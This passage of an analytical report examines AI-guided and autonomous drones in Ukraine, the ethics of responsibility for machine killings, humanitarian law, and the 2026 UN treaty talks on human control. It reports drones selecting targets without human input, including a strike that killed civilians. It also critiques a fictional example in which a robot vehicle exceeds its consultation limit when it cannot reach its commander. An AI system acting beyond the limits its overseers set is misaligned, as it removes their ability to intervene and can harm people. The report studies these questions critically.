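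Engineers have improved radio links as well. The Bumblebee switches frequencies to avoid jamming and can take commands over the internet. In 2025 a crew in Kyiv used one to hit a Russian van about 300 miles away. So armies facing jammers can put some effort into keeping operators connected to their drones.

Keeping a human operator connected to a drone does not protect civilians if the operator wants to attack them. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* lists fibre-optic drones among the weapons in a Russian campaign. The campaign also used "human safari" tactics, in which operators hunt individual people, including civilians, with drones.

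### Numbers and hit rates

| System | Reported use | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Underdog module (Ukraine) | Over 50,000 delivered by the end of 2025 | The New York Times, without naming a source |
| X-Drone software (Ukraine) | Over 30,000 weapons by late 2025 | The company's founder |
| Bumblebee (Ukraine) | Over 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025 | The maker's sales pamphlet |
| Hornet (Ukraine) | Over 10,000 in three months to September 2026 | One unnamed defence source |
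| Molniya-2 (Russia) | About 2,200 launches in September 2025 | CSIS, from published reports |
| Lancet (Russia) | About 400 launches in September 2025 | CSIS, from published reports |

The Hornet, also from Schmidt's venture, is a fixed-wing drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres. Ukraine has used more than 10,000 of them in strikes against Russia, and most of the strikes used AI guidance, according to a source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). A newer Ukrainian drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, takes over from its pilot for the last 500 metres. Dozens of units use it, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

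These rows count different things, so adding them would be misleading. A delivered module may go unused, and a launched Molniya may never use its tracking software, even though every mass-produced version has it. It is unclear how much the Lancet's software does. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the Lancet as a drone that identifies and crashes into targets independently. A Lancet operator said he could switch on an AI feature for the final approach, but Ukrainian specialists who studied one video of a strike on a naval drone told CSIS that a person had probably steered the Lancet to the end.

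Ukraine's supply of AI-guided drones has grown fast, though perhaps more slowly than it hoped. In early 2025, Breaking Defense (2025) reported that about 10,000 of Ukraine's drones, or 0.5 per cent of its purchases, had AI guidance. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought that year, or about a million. Underdog and X-Drone together account for roughly 80,000. Other suppliers added to that number, but at the end of the year drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds.

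The published hit rates are high. The Bumblebee's pamphlet claims direct hits in more than 70 per cent of attacks with terminal guidance. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the U.S. Army War College, says AI raised accuracy from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that a Russian Telegram channel that takes Ukrainian drones apart put the Hornet's success rate above 80 per cent. The channel had no reason to advertise a Ukrainian weapon, though it may have wanted to alarm Russian commanders into buying defences.

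Kirichenko's figures imply that AI makes a hit between 1.6 and 2.7 times as likely. Breaking Defense's article says three or four times. Both can be right only if pilots flying manually hit with 20 to 27 per cent of their drones, which is below the range the Ukrainian official gave. The sources may also measure hit rates from different stages of the flight. Suppose pilots launch 100 drones, 60 get close enough to lock on, and 80 per cent of those hit. The hit rate is then 80 per cent of locks but 48 per cent of launches, and sellers would naturally advertise the higher figure.

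Combat videos are poor evidence of success rates because soldiers choose which ones to publish. If a unit films 100 attacks, half of them successful, and posts 20 hits and one miss, viewers will see a success rate of 95 per cent. Independent counts cover few attacks. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, cites 130 analyst-assessed strikes by medium-range drones on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026. Over the summer, Ukraine reportedly used more than 3,000 Hornets a month. The two figures cover different months and targets, so they do not give a hit rate, but most attacks evidently leave no public evidence that outsiders can examine.

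### Searching for a type of target

With other software, a person supplies an area and a type of target, and the drone chooses the specific target. X-Drone's long-range drones fly to a place such as a seaport, then use their cameras to find a warship or a fuel tank. The founder says this prevents a drone from flying 500 kilometres and narrowly missing. He also says the company's quadcopters can attack Russian soldiers with or without a human in the loop. A pilot can abort an attack the software has chosen, but only while the communications link works. According to *Ukranian Drones*, it was unclear in December 2025 whether any of these drones had yet hunted people on its own.

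Another Ukrainian manufacturer says its drones have already finished an attack alone. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report of a single test near Bakhmut about two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they met, and two Russian soldiers died. The claim rests on the manufacturer's word, and the journal qualifies it with "if true".

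The evidence on Russian drones is better because Ukraine can examine those it shoots down. Ukrainian military intelligence described a drone called the V2U in June 2025, and Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reported the agency's claims with some caution. V2Us captured that June and July had mobile-phone modems, so an operator could have communicated with them. Those captured in October and November had no means of communication but carried an Nvidia computer able to run image-recognition software. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

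One of the main examples of V2U drones choosing their own targets is weaker evidence than their hardware. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. But V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the seven. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) lists press reports of V2Us injuring people at a market, but adds no evidence of its own about who or what chose the target.

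The best-documented case is an attack on a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Molniya drone hit a wall as it approached and killed three civilians, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that Russian operators had programmed it to fly to that station, where its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

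Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's report, sets out the evidence. The drones, a group of about six, had no antennas and were sending no radio signals. They carried unencrypted Nvidia computers, in which Ukrainian experts found terrain images and code for recognising particular kinds of target. Reporters photographed the computers inside two other drones from the attacks on the city, and Nvidia confirmed what they were.

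A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio, but a drone flying to stored coordinates would not need an antenna either. Only the code shows that the software was choosing among objects, and the public account of the code comes from Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with Russia. The case is still much stronger evidence than a manufacturer's claim, because it combines captured hardware with a known attack and named victims.

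It is less clear how much autonomy contributed to the deaths. People chose to attack a petrol station in a city, and a piloted drone could have killed the same three people. A pilot would have had a chance to see Bubynets running and steer the drone away, although an army that picks such a target might not want its pilots to do that.

The drone in Zaporizhzhia also had little choice to make. A circle 50 metres in radius would cover a petrol station, while one 5 kilometres in radius is 10,000 times as large and could contain a town. Recognition software may cope well with tanks and howitzers because few other things look like them. But both armies also move soldiers in civilian vehicles, as Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out, and the software may not be able to identify who is using a van from camera images.

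Russia may already have moved beyond testing. Three days before the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, a drone specialist known as Flash said Russian forces had begun using autonomous Molniyas there on a mass scale, the Ukrainian news site DSnews reported (Kostenko, 2026). Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in Crimea, its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said. Meduza had found no reports of deaths from those tests by late August.

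### Groups of drones

There is little evidence of true swarms, in which drones coordinate among themselves. V2Us have flown in groups of six or seven with markings painted on their wings, and CSIS infers that the drones may use their cameras to recognise one another by these markings. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted swarm control since 2021, but the Ukrainian soldiers CSIS interviewed could not confirm that anyone had used it in combat.

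Ukrainian crews coordinate attacks themselves. In one, three Bumblebees and an ordinary drone destroyed a howitzer under a log roof. The first Bumblebee set fire to the howitzer's camouflage net, the second broke a hole in the roof, the ordinary drone flew in through it, and the last Bumblebee scattered mines around the site. The strikes came no more than two minutes apart. A Bumblebee needs a person to designate its target.

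A Ukrainian system called Pasika automates an earlier stage. One pilot can launch dozens of drones, send them to a point on a map and leave them hovering there. Unlike the swarm in the American trials, Pasika leaves the last step to pilots, who fly the drones into the attack one at a time.

It also means the pilot must decide faster. A drone launched from the usual distance often takes more than 20 minutes to reach its final approach. One already hovering a mile from the target would need about a minute at 100 kilometres an hour, so a pilot with several waiting might have to choose a new target every minute.

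## Legal and ethical analysis: what control can mean without constant supervision

If the Russian drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had no radio link, as Ukrainian officials say, nobody could have recalled it. Armies have strong reasons to keep using such weapons. Philosophers and lawyers have therefore asked what people should be required to do when they cannot supervise an attack, and who should be held responsible if it goes wrong.

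### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what some weapons do. In his example, an uncrewed aircraft's AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have put down their weapons and want to surrender. The AI does this for its own reasons, such as a calculation that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because it has malfunctioned or misread the scene. A human pilot who did the same would face a war-crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when an AI made the decision.

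Sparrow starts from the moral premise that an army may use a weapon only if somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He writes that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. There is also a practical reason, since courts cannot punish war crimes without a culprit. Sparrow accepts that wars produce some accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame for the deaths they cause.

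He considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine could be held responsible, and rejects all three. The programmers may have warned buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong target, and if it learns from experience, they can neither predict nor control what it does later. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

Sparrow thinks an officer who orders the use of a merely unreliable weapon can be held responsible for what it does, just as we already hold officers responsible for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them, so he thinks it would be unfair to punish the officer for those actions.

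The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy, and Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever be capable of this. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, so sending it to war would still put a person at risk. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to bear responsibility themselves.

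The argument covers fewer weapons than its title suggests. Sparrow thought that the autonomous weapons of 2007 raised no ethical problems beyond those of other long-range weapons, and the same is probably true of a drone that compares camera images with stored patterns. But he saw that a similar problem can arise even when a human makes the final decision. A pilot who fires at a symbol on a screen relies on the software that put it there, as the Patriot crew did in 2003, and it is unclear who should be held responsible if the symbol is wrong.

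The simplest reply to Sparrow is that the officer chose to switch the weapon on. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) adds that the officer knew the weapon would act by itself, and so could have foreseen that it might make errors. That seems enough to blame the officer for taking a risk, but it is not enough to treat the officer as having decided to kill surrendering soldiers, the crime in Sparrow's example.

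Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue against the comparison with child soldiers. They hold that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible for killings by the children the group abducted in and around Uganda. Likewise, someone who hands a learner driver the car keys and stays at home is negligent, and so responsible for the crash, even if the learner could nearly drive. This reply is strong because it makes the weapon's independence a reason to blame whoever deployed it, but it is weaker when an officer had good grounds to trust the weapon.

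For such cases, Simpson and Müller borrow the engineering concept of a tolerance level, meaning how reliable a system has to be. An engineer must build a bridge to a set standard, an official must inspect it, and drivers must respect the weight limit. At least one of them is to blame if the bridge collapses in conditions it should have withstood, but perhaps nobody is if a flood expected once in 300 years destroys a sound bridge. With weapons, public authorities would decide how often a system may attack the wrong people, engineers would build it to that standard, and commanders would use it only in the conditions that the standard assumes.

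This divides blame sensibly but leaves part of the gap open. Simpson and Müller accept that if the standard allowed one attack on a civilian for every 100 on combatants, nobody might be to blame for that civilian's death. Somebody might still owe compensation, as a drug company may for a rare side effect of a medicine it was right to sell. The scheme also needs figures for wrongful attacks, but the success rates that drone makers publish in Ukraine count only hits. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks instead to the chain of command, which already divides responsibility among people of different ranks.

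Even if someone is morally to blame, a court may be unable to convict them. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, commanders can be guilty of their forces' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that knowing a weapon's capabilities does not mean a commander should have known what it would do, because a system that acts at machine speed may give no warning before the harm occurs. A machine also cannot form the criminal intent that a human subordinate could. The paper points to Crootof's proposal for "war torts", which would hold the state responsible instead of an individual. That might compensate the victims' relatives, but it would not give them the accountable person Sparrow thinks they deserve.

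### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions, called tracking and tracing, that a system and its users must meet for someone to fairly be held responsible for what the system does.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts those reasons depend on. It must also respond correctly if the facts change. One example of failure is image software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

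Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

We can apply both conditions to a drone that searches 33 square miles, a circle about 10 kilometres across, for radar vehicles and attacks any it finds. That is the area given for LOCAAS, a munition Sparrow described in 2007. The drone's commander wants to destroy the enemy's air-defence radars without killing civilians or friendly troops. To test tracking, we can change the facts one at a time and ask whether the drone would do what the commander wants.

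| Change in the facts | What the commander would want | What the drone would need |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is a lorry with a satellite dish | No attack | Reliable recognition of vehicle types |
| A real radar is parked beside a block of flats | Probably no attack | A way to detect civilians and weigh the harm to them |
| The crew are beside the radar with their hands up | No attack | Recognition of surrender |
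| Friendly troops have captured the radar | No attack | Up-to-date positions of friendly forces |
| A ceasefire begins after launch | No attack | A working link, or a time limit that has already expired |

Object recognition deals only with the first row, so a drone could identify radar vehicles perfectly and still fail to account for most of what its commander cares about.

Engineers can make the drone respond to more of these facts, or the commander can send it where they are unlikely to arise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest a similar approach for self-driving cars, which could have separate lanes if they cannot handle cyclists. Most of the problems in the table are unlikely during a 20-minute search of empty desert far from friendly troops, but not during a six-hour search on the edge of a town. The same drone with the same software can therefore be under meaningful human control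 on one mission but not on another.

Tracing can fail even when everyone is conscientious. Suppose the drone's programmer knows that its software learned from pictures of vehicles in summer woodland, but assumes the commander will allow for this. The commander accepts responsibility for the attack but believes the drone works anywhere. Nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so the tracing condition is not met, and naming the commander as responsible on a form would not change that.

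Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, lists what a general should consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether staff could shut it down immediately. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who cite the list, doubt that commanders will manage all this merely because official procedures require it. To satisfy tracing, the radar drone's commander would have to learn how the drone fails and refuse missions in untested conditions.

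Meeting both conditions does not make an attack right. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot spare civilians, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, has meaningful control over it and is guilty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify how reliably a system must respond to reasons, or whose reasons count. Testers cannot try every change in the facts, so the evidence that a trained model meets the tracking condition will always be incomplete.

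### Planning and command

The philosopher Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, holds that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast this with Roorda's view that careful use of NATO's targeting procedures can be enough even if nobody takes part in the final attack.

Merel Ekelhof, who studies how armed forces choose targets, similarly argues that control is spread across the targeting process. Analysts, lawyers, planners and commanders each decide part of a strike, so anyone who looks only at the person who fires misses much of the human control. Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) cites Ekelhof's later work with Giacomo Persi Paoli among models that cover a weapon's whole life, from research and testing to retirement.

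A commander who took this view would focus more on the plan than on keeping a link to the radar drone. The staff would establish where the radars were likely to be, who lived nearby and how soon the intelligence would go out of date. The danger is that everyone relies on somebody else's check, or that a vital finding never reaches the people who need it, as happened before the Minab strike.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, would replace the word "control". They find that existing definitions usually call for trained operators, enough time and means to intervene, a predictable weapon and clear accountability. They object that close supervision wastes much of the benefit of autonomy and depends on communications that an enemy can disrupt. They prefer mission command, in which officers tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them decide how.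 The commander of a machine would likewise set its purpose, its limits and the events it must report.

Their worked example is a fictional medical evacuation rather than an attack. A robot vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital must consult the commander if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, detects that the message was not delivered, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves it afterwards.

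Hepworth and colleagues treat this as the initiative a good subordinate would show. That is reasonable for an ambulance, but the vehicle relaxed its limit just when the commander could no longer intervene. A radar drone that treated its search boundary the same way might follow a target into a town and report doing so only later. Its commander would need to set some limits that the drone could never relax, including the search area, the type of target and the time it must stop. Hepworth and colleagues also accept that the mutual trust that mission command relies on does not carry over to machines.

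### Handlers

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) models human-machine teams on soldiers and the dogs that accompany them into combat. A handler can't read a dog's mind but can train with it, learn when it is likely to misbehave, and decide when to let it off the leash. Wood finds the centaur model inadequate because it obscures how independently an AI system can act. He thinks people who work with such a system need to be familiar with it more than they need a full explanation of how it works.

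The radar drone's handler would join the project while engineers were still training the software, and would try to trick it with decoys and unusual vehicles. After each mission, the handler would help find out what had gone wrong. An officer could order a search, but the handler would judge whether the drone suited the conditions. The handler could also halt a strike and would answer for the result. This comes close to satisfying the tracing condition, since the same person understands the system and accepts responsibility for it.

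The model may be hard to apply to weapons made in large numbers. No handler could know each of Ukraine's thousands of Hornets. Handlers could still get to know the drones' shared software, but an update might change its behaviour overnight. Wood warns that networked systems, unlike dogs, can spread one error across many weapons.

Handlers might also become too attached. Wood repeats a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Wood calls his model a sketch and gives no measurements of how accurate a handler's instincts about an AI would be.

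### Distributed agency

Bode questions the idea that a human stands above a machine and directs it. She argues that agency, the capacity to decide and act, comes from the interaction between people and machines. She calls this distributed agency, and places different ways of working on a spectrum according to how much room they leave for human judgement. For example, an officer may choose freely from a ranked list of targets, but the software and its designers have already shaped the options.

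Bode wants armed forces to map where each use of AI falls on this spectrum and decide which tasks machines can have more influence over. She suggests that processing data may be less of a problem than nominating targets. The radar drone's commander would therefore examine the decision to launch as well as people's choices about which training images to use, which types of vehicle to attack, and how closely an object had to match before the drone would dive.

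This helps explain how people can lose practical authority while still approving every decision. Bode uses Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a process they barely influenced. But a commander can't tell from a spectrum where to stop, and if people take distributed agency to mean distributed blame, everyone involved can blame someone else. Bode wants the mapping to lead to practical guidelines, but leaves politicians and armed forces to set the limits.

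### Re-entering the loop

In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp assume that states will eventually field weapons that operate without human involvement, and ask how people could step back in. Their example is a Soviet officer who declined to report an apparent missile attack, even though the computers rated the warning as highly reliable. The warning was false, and his decision may have prevented a nuclear war.

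For the radar drone, their approach would require a command to stop or redirect it, someone with the authority to use that command, and training that encouraged them to do so. The approach would be useless if the drone had no link, or if the operator had as little time as the crew of the Gravely.

Jensen and Sharp would also punish people whose unjustified overrides made matters worse, while excusing reasonable decisions that turned out badly. Officers may not trust investigators to tell the two apart. After the second Patriot accident, an Army board recommended reprimanding an officer for failing to abort a missile. Under this proposal, an officer who aborted the wrong missile could also be punished. That threat could make people more reluctant to overrule a machine.

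Jensen and Sharp think that commanders who cannot at least turn a weapon off cannot be held responsible if it goes astray. Simpson and Müller's argument about negligence suggests that they can, because a commander who launches a weapon knowing that nobody can stop it is responsible for that decision. The negligence argument seems better, since otherwise an army could escape responsibility by removing the off switch.

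### What the law requires of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL) applies whichever model an army adopts. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

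The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts its central principles. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes a separate duty to review each new weapon for legality before using it.

Proportionality depends on what a reasonable attacker would have expected from the information available at the time. An attack that kills civilians is therefore not automatically illegal, and a reckless attack is not excused because civilians happened to escape harm.

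Lawyers disagree on whether a person must make these judgements for each target. Jensen and Sharp report that some states and the International Committee of the Red Cross think the law requires human input into lethal decisions, which would mean at least a person on the loop. They cite their own earlier work for the opposing argument that the law requires a competent and reasonable analysis but does not require a human to perform it.

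When a commander must make the necessary judgements depends largely on what counts as one attack. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the enemy, but does not say how large an area or how long a period one attack can cover. If the radar drone's whole search is a single attack, its commander could make those judgements before launch. If every dive at a vehicle is a separate attack, there is a stronger case that somebody must judge each one.

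The difference can determine whether a strike goes ahead. For example, a radar might be equally likely to be in any of ten places. A strike would kill no civilians in nine of them but 30 in the tenth, which is beside a clinic, so the average is three deaths. A commander who thought three deaths acceptable might approve the search but refuse a strike beside the clinic if asked about it separately. Excluding the area around the clinic would solve the problem, but only if the commander knows the clinic is there.

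The duty to cancel an attack raises a similar difficulty. If the drone's camera records children near a radar but nobody can see the picture, the danger has not become apparent to any person, so on a narrow reading nobody has broken the rule. A reading closer to the rule's purpose is that the commander should have chosen a weapon that could report the change, if one was available and would have worked. But that reading would also cast doubt on the use of some ordinary missiles that nobody can recall after launch.

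*Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the states in the UN talks have affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines. That means humans must answer for an attack, but it does not settle when a human has to make the decision.

### Dignity and results

Some people would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons followed the law better than soldiers do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this as an objection in principle that it is wrong to let a machine control whether a human being lives or dies, however advanced the machine is. They name the Holy See among those who have taken this position.

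The case for requiring human judgement in decisions to kill is easiest to see from the victim's side. A soldier can recognise the target as a person, and can hesitate, show mercy or refuse. A machine that selects people by matching patterns may kill someone because a score passed a threshold, without anybody having considered whether that person should die. More accurate software would not remove this objection. Many people would oppose letting a computer pass death sentences even if it condemned fewer innocent people than judges do, because they think the accused is owed another person's judgement.

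Sparrow expresses a similar concern in his belief that someone must accept responsibility for killing an enemy. Such weapons may also morally harm the people who use them. Bode cites work by Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz on how AI can make killing systematic and routine, which weakens the capacity for moral judgement of those who use force.

One reply is that war has rarely given its victims this kind of consideration. Gunners who shell a wood do not think about each person in it. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response to a later article by Sparrow, calls the moral difference between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. Defenders of the dignity objection can answer that the gunners at least decided to attack the people in that wood. They can also condemn some accepted weapons. Sparrow argued in 2007 that anti-personnel mines show disrespect for human life because nobody decides whom they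 kill. Most states have agreed to ban these mines.

A more serious reply is that results matter more than whether a human makes the decision. If a machine would kill fewer civilians, more civilians would die if we insisted on a human decision, and they have dignity too. A parent whose child is killed in an air strike may find little comfort in knowing an officer approved it.

Simpson and Müller attribute the simplest version of this argument, that autonomous weapons are justified if fewer people die, to the roboticist Ronald Arkin. They think a lower total is not enough, because it can hide a greater danger to some people. In their example, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 are expected to die. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves 11 by cutting the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raising it to 1 in 100,000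 for the other million. This second policy saves more lives but makes those million people five times as likely to die as they were before.

Simpson and Müller therefore set two conditions. Civilians on the other side must face less risk than they would from an all-human force, and that risk must be as low as technologically feasible. As with targeting software, the comparison has to cover the whole campaign, because cheap drones could make each strike safer but lead to many more strikes. Simpson and Müller call it a "deep and difficult question" whether autonomous weapons would reduce the risk, and the evidence from Gaza, Iran and Ukraine does not settle it.

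Their conditions also protect only civilians, because they assume combatants have no complaint if the enemy kills them. The dignity objection applies to anyone a machine selects as a target, including soldiers, so reducing civilian deaths cannot fully answer it. The objection is stronger against a drone that hunts individual soldiers than against one that hunts radar vehicles, though the vehicles may have people inside. Someone who takes both arguments seriously could accept the radar drone over an empty desert but reject a drone that hunts people, even if that drone never killed a civilian.

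## The treaty talks: what states require of human control

The 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have been trying to agree on how much human control the law should require. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that in 2013 they agreed to hold a first informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) later took over the work. The group decides by consensus, so any state can block a text. The texts it adopts are therefore good evidence of what even reluctant governments will accept on paper, though not of how their armed forces behave.

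### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

The demand for "meaningful human control" sets a minimum for every weapon, because some kinds of human involvement would be too weak to count. The GGE's drafts instead used "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which lets the amount and timing of control vary. A crew might need less control over a gun that fires at missiles on the open sea than over a drone above a town. This flexibility is sensible, but it also lets a government call almost any level of control appropriate. Delegates repeatedly complained that the phrase was vague, as the law professor Aurel Sari notes in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026).

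At a consultation in 2025, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegates whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and attacks a target, or whether people could sometimes exercise control more indirectly, for instance before the weapon starts selecting (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). The group had already leaned towards the second answer in 2023, when its conclusions included limits on types of target and on the duration and scope of operations (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*).

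Supporters of the older phrase noticed the shift. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the group's last session on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) still uses the word in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a November statement that calls on states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

### The text of September 2026

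The GGE adopted its final report by consensus, officially on 4 September 2026. The chair had proposed stopping the clock that afternoon, and according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The report sets out "elements" that a future instrument could contain, but is not itself binding.

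The adopted text is best compared with the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, a draft on which the group had provisionally agreed. Human Rights Watch describes many of the later cuts. Nihon Jiji Shimbun, a Japanese news site, summarises the adopted text.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", as two speakers quoted it |
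| Law to comply with | International law, in particular IHL | IHL only |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed |
| Making or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States must refrain, apart from a few for training and countermeasures | Removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | References removed |
| Stopping the weapon | Timely deactivation, or a mechanism such as self-destruction | Ability to stop or disable it where feasible |

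The word order in the first row matters. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement of 1 September, Human Rights Watch urged delegates to link "human" to both "judgment" and "control", but they apparently did not. Türkiye, shortly before the adoption, and the chair, presenting the report a week later, both spoke of "control and human judgment", in which "human" describes only the judgement. Both quotations come from automatic transcripts, but the software is unlikely to have misheard two speakers on different days in the same way. Neither speaker said "context-appropriate", though they may have been shortening the phrase.

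Read literally, the new wording would let software supply the control, for example by keeping a drone inside a boundary. The practical effect is probably smaller because, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the report still places these weapons under responsible human command and states that responsibility cannot pass to machines. But a government that wants less supervision now has some support in the text.

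Most of the cuts came late. On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft without the paragraph on making and acquiring unlawful weapons. He explained, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. Switzerland called this draft the minimum basis for moving forward, and Brazil said any further dilution would be untenable. The draft still required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The adopted report omitted those words too, and both countries accepted it. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on the changes.

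### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

Paragraph 25 of the report describes a LAWS as one or more weapons combined with technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. A weapon still counts as a LAWS if people chose the kind of target beforehand. The final version adds an exclusion for attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out decide the specific target and the timing.

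Before the adoption, the chair recorded how the group understood two of the phrases, according to a United Nations transcript. "Is capable of" refers to what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed for. "A specific group of targets" means a group that people have picked out, such as a particular enemy formation. If people name only a class of target and the system selects which objects in that class to attack, the exclusion does not apply.

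The exclusion resembles the American idea of a semi-autonomous weapon, which a US Senate bill published by govinfo defines as one intended to attack only targets, or particular groups of targets, that an operator has already chosen. Unlike the exclusion, the bill's definition depends on intent. A manufacturer can say that it intends a drone to hit only what a pilot selects, even if the drone's software could also search for targets by itself. The chair said the GGE had considered wording based on purpose and had not adopted it.

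Delegates also argued over the verb "identify", which they dropped in May 2025 and restored in December. Sari would remove it again, because identification and selection are long processes shared between people and machines, and people always do some of the identifying when they decide what a target looks like. If the rules cover only weapons that perform all three functions alone, a state could give a person a token part in one of them and claim that the rules do not apply.

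### Three cases

An air-defence gun in automatic mode fits the description. The crew of a Phalanx set the criteria for a threat, and the gun selects the objects that meet them. The crew can stop the gun, but this does not change its status, because it does not need their intervention. Patriot in automatic mode also fits the description, and it has killed people although it was meant for use against missiles.

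Whether the gun is a LAWS in manual mode is less clear. It can still fire by itself, which counts towards including it, but the operator chooses each target and when to fire, which the exclusion covers. The navy may keep the gun in either mode, since classifying it as a LAWS only means that the report's expectations apply.

The drone that hit the warehouse near Borysivka falls outside the description because its pilot chose the building and the moment of attack, even though the link then failed and nobody could have called the drone back. The report's measures on control therefore barely apply to terminal guidance, although the ordinary law of attack still does. A drone sent to a port to find any warship would fall inside the description. A drone whose crew had been watching three particular lorries and told it to hit any of them would probably fall outside, because the crew had identified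 the group.

The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is harder to classify. If Ukrainian officials are right, Russian operators chose the station and software chose what to hit there. The station could count as the specific target, or only as the area where the software was to look for one. A state that wanted to avoid the rules would say it was the target. It could say the same about a factory or a harbour, but the larger the place, the less convincing the claim would be.

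The description does not cover software that proposes targets for an officer to approve, such as Lavender and Maven, because these systems do not fire anything and a person formally makes the selection. The report treats an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds the same as one who studies the file for an hour. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, recommends that states consider whether decision-support systems need separate talks. Including them in the present talks would bring in a great deal of ordinary planning software and give opponents another reason to object, but without them the GGE's work does not cover the systems whose use in Gaza raised the most serious doubts about human approval.

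### Limits instead of supervision

Paragraph 36 lists ways to keep weapons that count as LAWS under control. The December draft is the fullest guide to what delegates meant.

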